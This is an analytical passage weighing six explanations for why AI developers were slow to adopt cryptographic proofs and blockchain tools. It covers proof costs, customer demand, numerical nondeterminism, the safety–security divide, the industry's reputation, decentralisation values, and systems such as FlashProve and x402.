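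FlashProve also partly narrows the distance between blockchain developers and AI developers. People who had worked on proofs for blockchains helped Anthropic build a proof system for its own purposes. The host can publish its commitment and send proofs straight to the customer, so the system needs no tokens, smart contracts or votes. Anthropic has not adopted the decentralised governance and infrastructure that the IC3 survey found missing from mainstream AI.

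## Explanations for the separation

In *User-Owned AI*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Nathan Labenz told Illia Polosukhin of NEAR that people sometimes describe AI and blockchains as "different camps that don't understand each other", but that the rivalry might be mostly made up. Much of what people have said about the causes of the separation is also based on impressions. Researchers and advocates have given six different reasons for it, which lead to different expectations about which tools AI developers would adopt and when.

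### Proofs took too much computation

The simplest reason is the amount of computation that proofs require. Baker and colleagues, who study how rival states could check an agreement on AI, wrote in July 2025 that zero-knowledge proofs still had "enormous compute overhead costs". They thought protected hardware might be far more applicable. People who work on provers agree about the problem. Xia and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that checking a proof takes little computation, but producing one is the bottleneck.

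Part of the problem is that AI chips are poorly suited to the mathematics of cryptographic proofs. Manufacturers design them to multiply numbers of 8 or 16 bits, while many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. To multiply two of these numbers, a processor that handles 32 bits at a time has to split each into eight pieces and multiply every piece of one by every piece of the other. This takes 64 multiplications by the ordinary method, and the processor must then reduce the result modulo a prime. Newer proof systems need fewer multiplications because they use numbers of 31 to 64 bits. But according to Xia and colleagues, provers until very recently did not use tensor cores, the parts of a graphics chip that do most of the arithmetic for AI.

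Proving has still become much faster. In 2024, zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass over 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion parameters, or 0.39 seconds per token. Attestable's August 2026 figure works out to 0.019 seconds per token for a model with 31 billion parameters. That is about 20 times faster with a model more than twice the size, although Attestable used a newer chip and the two systems may not be equally secure.

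AI developers mostly did not adopt early even the tools that add little computation or delay, which suggests that these overheads were not the main obstacle. Attestation adds around 5% to the computation on a single graphics chip, yet in May 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon gave business customers no way to check that a model had run in protected hardware. Splitting a large model across several protected chips was a harder problem, which accounts for some of the delay. Checking a model's signature during download adds less than 0.1% to the delivery time, but operators of the servers that load models still have to arrange this check themselves.

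The separation may also have helped keep proofs slow. Xia and colleagues reviewed twenty representative designs for hardware that speeds up proofs, and only three of the teams reported testing their design on a machine-learning model or circuit. All three used convolutional networks, which mostly process images. Designers who never test a language model can easily miss what is special about one, such as weights that stay the same from request to request. A prover could reuse some of its work on those weights, and Xia and colleagues now list this among the most promising directions for research.

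### Customers accepted the company's word

A second explanation is that few customers wanted proofs. *Decentralized AI*, an undated opinion piece by someone who likes the technology, says, "Most users and enterprises are fine trusting OpenAI". It compares this with cloud storage, where customers stayed with Amazon instead of moving to Filecoin, a blockchain network for storing files, and concludes that verification has appealed more to builders than to buyers. This is one person's impression, with no sales figures or survey behind it.

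The economic reasoning is sound, though. If a customer thinks there is a 1% chance that a host has swapped the model, and would lose one cent if it had, a check is worth a hundredth of a cent. If a smart contract is about to lend $10,000 based on a credit score, with the same 1% risk of losing the money, a check is worth up to $100. The customer can also complain, sue or change supplier, whereas a blockchain payment is irreversible and the borrower may be anonymous.

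As one would expect, demand appeared first on blockchains. Allen and colleagues consider zkML most compelling where a model's output controls a valuable transaction and rerunning the model would take too much computation. Two of their three examples come from lending. Qiro runs credit-risk models on borrowers' data and posts proofs on a blockchain, so that investors can confirm which model approved a loan. Sentiment Protocol has explored proofs for forecasts of market volatility, which could be used to adjust how much customers may borrow against their deposits. In the third, a demonstration from NovaNet, an AI agent runs a model to decide whether to authorise a payment, and a hash of the proof goes on a blockchain.

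Polosukhin, an AI researcher who turned to blockchains early, also did so out of a practical need, but he needed a way to pay people rather than a way to check models. In 2017 his company wanted to teach machines to write code and hired computer science students around the world to produce training examples. Many were hard to pay. Students in China used WeChat Pay instead of bank accounts, and Ukrainian law required people who received dollars to sell half of them. The company looked for a blockchain that could handle many small payments, found none it liked and decided to build one, which it expected to take six months.

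The best evidence for weak demand is that researchers who used unofficial resellers didn't check which model had answered, although their results depended on it. These resellers appeared in the code behind 187 academic papers. Comparing a reseller's answers with the developer's own would probably have cost little, since a statistical audit of an open-weight endpoint cost less than a dollar in 2024.

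However, demand is hard to measure when there is nothing to buy. A hospital can't choose a provider that attaches proofs to its answers if none exists. Some customers may also not know what they could ask for. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists several things besides the model that customers of closed models can't check, including the precision of the model's arithmetic, any hidden prompt, and how much hidden reasoning the model did. IC3, the consortium behind the survey by Allen and colleagues, has a project called IMMACULATE that looks for model substitution and overcharging on tokens.

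### Exact proofs and approximate models

Ari Juels, who co-edited the survey, has given the best-known account of a technical mismatch. In the June 2026 press release for the work by Allen and colleagues, Juels calls cryptography and blockchains a "hard" technology because their security properties are rigorous and their programs give unambiguous results. Juels calls AI "soft" because nobody fully understands the models or can fully trust them. "Combining the two naively can be like soldering Jell-O," Juels says, but a good combination could "channel AI's fluid power into secure and reliable systems".

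Two runs of an AI model can differ in the last digits even when nobody has cheated, which is a serious problem for methods that compare results bit by bit. Arbitrum and Optimism, two networks that take work off the Ethereum blockchain, settle disputes by finding the first instruction on which two runs differ. To do this, they keep the program's memory in a Merkle tree and update the tree after every write. With a billion entries, each write takes about 30 hashes, and a language model writes billions of numbers while producing an answer. Allen and colleagues think this is probably why such systems have not handled machine learning.

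Engineers have found ways to work around the numerical problem. TAO, one of the systems in the survey, sets a tolerance for each operation in the model, based on the rounding rules for floating-point numbers and on measurements from real chips. It accepts any result within the tolerance. If someone challenges a result, the protocol narrows the dispute to one operation, then either checks that operation against the theoretical error limit or has a committee rerun it. A dishonest host can still make small changes within any tolerance.

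Song is designed to prove answers from models as companies normally serve them, with low-precision arithmetic and random sampling of tokens. In tests on five models, its checks raised no false alarms in about 1.85 million blocks of matrix multiplication and 1.96 million rows of other operations. This is good evidence that honest hosts would pass, but it is little evidence of how many dishonest ones would fail. The system is at an early stage. One proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a graphics chip, and part of the argument that the proofs reveal nothing is unfinished.

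The other kind of softness concerns meaning, because nobody can write down exactly what makes an answer wise or harmless. Better provers will not change this. If it had been the main cause of the separation, reducing the computation needed for proofs would have made no difference, and cryptographers would have had little to offer AI developers in 2026. FlashProve avoids the problem by proving only that the arithmetic was done correctly.

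The mismatch explains why the work was slow better than it explains why so few people were doing it. CryptoNets, a Microsoft-led project from 2016, had already shown that cryptographers were willing to rebuild a neural network from operations their tools could handle.

### Safety inside the model and security around it

Teams that build AI models usually try to make them safer by changing how they behave, for example by training them to refuse dangerous requests or by filtering their answers. Security researchers pay more attention to the system around the model, including who can change its weights. Allen and colleagues argue that the AI community generally works at the level of the model, and that this will be inadequate as AI agents gain access to more infrastructure.

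*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar divide between AI safety and AI security, which "historically evolved separately". Safety researchers have mostly studied accidents, and security researchers have mostly studied attacks. If a model fails dangerously on one ordinary request in a million, a safety engineer might reasonably work on a more common problem first. But an attacker who discovers the right request can cause the failure every time. Security researchers therefore plan for the worst case, while safety researchers often estimate averages.

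Funding was split the same way. The US National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems excluded research on securing them against adversaries. A separate programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded work on defending AI systems against attacks. Qi and colleagues also cite an influential 2016 paper on AI safety, whose first author, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic. The paper concentrated on accidents.

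Other writers agree that the divide exists but disagree about what to do. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) attributes it to the different tools used for unintended failures and deliberate attacks, and argues for a clear boundary between the two fields. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) instead treats an attack as one kind of hazard, so a safety assessment can include security. It also warns that security methods alone are poorly suited to measuring the harm an AI system may do.

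These sources make the divide the best documented of the six explanations, but they fit the present question imperfectly because the "AI security" they discuss mostly means defending a model against outsiders. Safety researchers, who study whether a model will harm people, and security researchers, who study whether an attacker will harm the model, both usually treat the developer as the party they are trying to help. They could therefore easily overlook model substitution, in which the company that runs the model is itself the suspect.

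If this explanation is right, AI safety researchers should become interested in cryptography once they start to think that the developer, the host or a rival state might cheat. Work on international agreements has had this effect, and philanthropists concerned about AI risk were funding research on assurance by the AViD workshop in May 2026.

### Reputation

Many people outside the blockchain industry associate it with speculation and fraud, and AI researchers may have avoided it for that reason. *Crypto, please leave AI alone*, an opinion column in Blockworks, which covers the industry, describes investors who made millions in 2017 from projects that probably never existed, and an iced tea company that renamed itself Long Blockchain. The columnist asks whether AI companies want the association, and concludes that "cryptocurrency may need AI, but AI may not need cryptocurrency".

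Distrust also has a financial cause. People who hold a project's tokens make money if others come to believe that AI needs those tokens. Gizmodo's *Crypto Promoters Say Blockchain Is the Future of AI* points out that projects such as Bittensor and Worldcoin have this incentive to exaggerate. An AI researcher who can't easily judge the cryptography might sensibly ignore such claims.

The exchange FTX, which collapsed in 2022, had much closer ties to AI developers. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had put about $500 million of FTX's money into Anthropic and funded work on risks from AI. According to Fortune (2025), the collapse brought scrutiny of effective altruism, a movement he supported that had close ties to AI safety. People in AI safety had obvious reasons to avoid anything that resembled FTX.

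Amodei's remarks about the episode give this explanation only limited support. In Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025), Amodei recalls that Bankman-Fried was enthusiastic about AI and interested in safety, which made him a good fit, but that Anthropic saw enough "red flags" to give him non-voting shares and no board seat. Amodei was describing distrust of one person, and did not mention avoiding blockchains in that account. Anthropic also accepted the money, so the industry's reputation did not prevent a very large investment before the collapse.

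Cryptocurrency's reputation may have prolonged the separation, but it can't have started it, because Vitalik Buterin was already calling for more contact in 2016, before the 2017 boom and six years before FTX failed. No AI developer quoted in these accounts gives reputation as a reason for rejecting a tool, so the evidence for this explanation is mostly anecdotal.

### Decentralisation and scale

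Many blockchain developers want to spread power widely, while the leading AI developers have succeeded by concentrating resources. On 9 February 2026, ten years after the 2016 essay, Buterin wrote on X about possible links between Ethereum and AI, and still worried that people think about the two from "completely separate philosophical" perspectives. In the post, which Coinspeaker (2026) reproduces in part, he returned to ideas he had set out two years earlier. He wanted Ethereum to help steer AI towards verifiable and decentralised uses, instead of simply making models more powerful.

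Worry about AI does not always bring people together either. In 2021 Buterin gave a large amount of cryptocurrency to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, but he has kept his distance from its campaigns. The institute's open letter of March 2023 asked governments to intervene if developers would not pause training the most powerful models. One plausible reason for Buterin's distance is that government intervention relies on central authority, which Ethereum's designers try to do without.

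Allen and colleagues trace these values to the cypherpunks, a movement of programmers whose tradition also produced BitTorrent and end-to-end encrypted messaging. Polosukhin expresses them in the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, saying that people who want AI to belong to its users must "build a movement, not a company". In *ZK API Usage Credits*, a discussion on an Ethereum research forum about private payments for AI services, one participant describes whoever runs the model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, as "an entity that we cannot trust at all". The remark need not be hostile, because cryptographers routinely assume the worst about every party in a design, including ones they like.

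AI developers had strong practical reasons to concentrate computing power. Amodei is among the firmest believers in scaling laws, the observation that models improve predictably with more computing power, data and parameters. Big Technology reports that OpenAI gave his GPT-3 project 50 to 60% of its computing power. Someone who had seen the results would probably have found little use for a network of volunteers with slow connections. So the two groups' values differ partly because their technologies seemed to require different things.

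Self-interest also partly explains the separation. Allen and colleagues write that AI developers have little commercial reason to give up control unless regulators or competitors force them to. One experiment, Inclusive.AI, let people from underserved groups vote on questions about AI and tested how the distribution of voting tokens affected the results. No leading developer has adopted anything similar. A company might refuse because it believes experts should decide or because it wants to keep its power, and an outsider couldn't tell which from the refusal alone.

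People on the blockchain side don't share a single philosophy of AI either. In *Who Controls AI Acceleration?*, a podcast debate released in April 2026 by the blockchain arm of the venture capital firm a16z, Buterin and the technology entrepreneur Guillaume Verdon discussed whether anyone can or should steer AI progress. Neither runs a company that trains leading language models.

### Testing the explanations against 2026

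If cost or lack of demand was the main cause of the separation, contact between cryptographers and AI developers should have grown in 2026. Proofs were getting cheaper, and people at leading developers had begun to say that a coordinated slowdown might be desirable, which would require ways to check on rivals. AI developers should have adopted cryptography but not blockchains if the main cause was reputation or values. Both happened, as Anthropic worked with cryptographers on FlashProve and the finished system has no blockchain.

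FlashProve doesn't need a blockchain, so even a company with no objection to blockchains would probably have left one out. For its phone service, Google records the hashes of its server programs in a public ledger, so AI developers will use a ledger when it helps them.

Payments and voting are more revealing, because a blockchain can offer something there that an ordinary log can't. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, and Cloudflare launched a payment system called x402 in May 2025. When an AI agent requests a paid web service, the server replies with the code 402, "Payment Required", and instructions for paying. The agent signs a payment in a stablecoin, a token tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar. A blockchain then settles the payment, which takes about two seconds on one network. Crypto Valley Journal's *The synergy between AI and blockchain is overstated* (2026) lists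 Google and Anthropic among the backers of the foundation behind x402. It also reports that Anthropic was testing usage-based billing with Skyfire, a start-up that handles stablecoin payments for agents.

Backing a foundation costs a large company little, and the backing was reported only in the trade press, so it doesn't show that either company relies on blockchain payments. But companies determined to avoid the blockchain industry's reputation would not have publicly backed the foundation. Anthropic also published FlashProve with co-authors from two blockchain companies. Reputation looks like the weakest of the six explanations, at least for recent years.

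Token voting, by contrast, requires little computation, so computing demands can't explain why AI developers have not adopted it. Their interest in payments but not in token voting suggests that they accept blockchain tools that leave their control intact and decline those that would share it. Zero-knowledge proofs fit the same pattern, since they let a company answer doubts about its model while keeping the weights secret. Values and self-interest therefore explain fairly well which tools AI developers ignored, but not why they were slow to adopt proofs and attestation, which threaten nobody's control.

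For those tools, cost and demand are the best explanations, and demand probably mattered more before 2026 because developers neglected cheap checks as well as expensive ones. The effects of cost and demand in 2026 can't be separated with confidence, since proofs got cheaper while the reasons for wanting them grew. The thefts of prompts that became public in November came too late to have motivated FlashProve, which Anthropic released on November 2. FlashProve's proofs wouldn't have prevented the thefts either, because they don't hide a prompt from the host. FlashProve came from a team that studies the risks of advanced models, not one that sells Claude, which suggests that concern about safety and oversight motivated the work more than customer requests did.

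The need for skilled labour may have been a seventh cause. Building a proof system long required a team of specialists, but AI has made that work easier. Claude helped to write FlashProve, which appeared in November 2026. That month Song, an independent researcher, published a system with 28 modules of computer-checked mathematics. *Sable*, also published that month, proves exact results for open-weight models, but it isn't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of its proofs would leak a closed model's weights. None of the three relies on a blockchain. If skilled labour was the main constraint, contact between the makers of proof systems and AI developers could have increased in 2026 even without a fall in computing costs or a rise in demand.

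One company's prototype is also a small sample. Only two of FlashProve's eight authors were Anthropic employees, so a few people with unusual interests could have produced it even if the company's general attitude had hardly changed.

Later product decisions will be more informative. A host that proved one in every 1,000 short requests with FlashProve would add about 7% to its computing costs, which is close to the overhead of attestation. Long documents still can't be proved, so cost and technical limits remain good reasons not to prove everything, but they are much weaker reasons not to offer sampled proofs for short requests. If developers still don't offer these in a year or two, the most likely explanation will be that too few customers or regulators asked for them.
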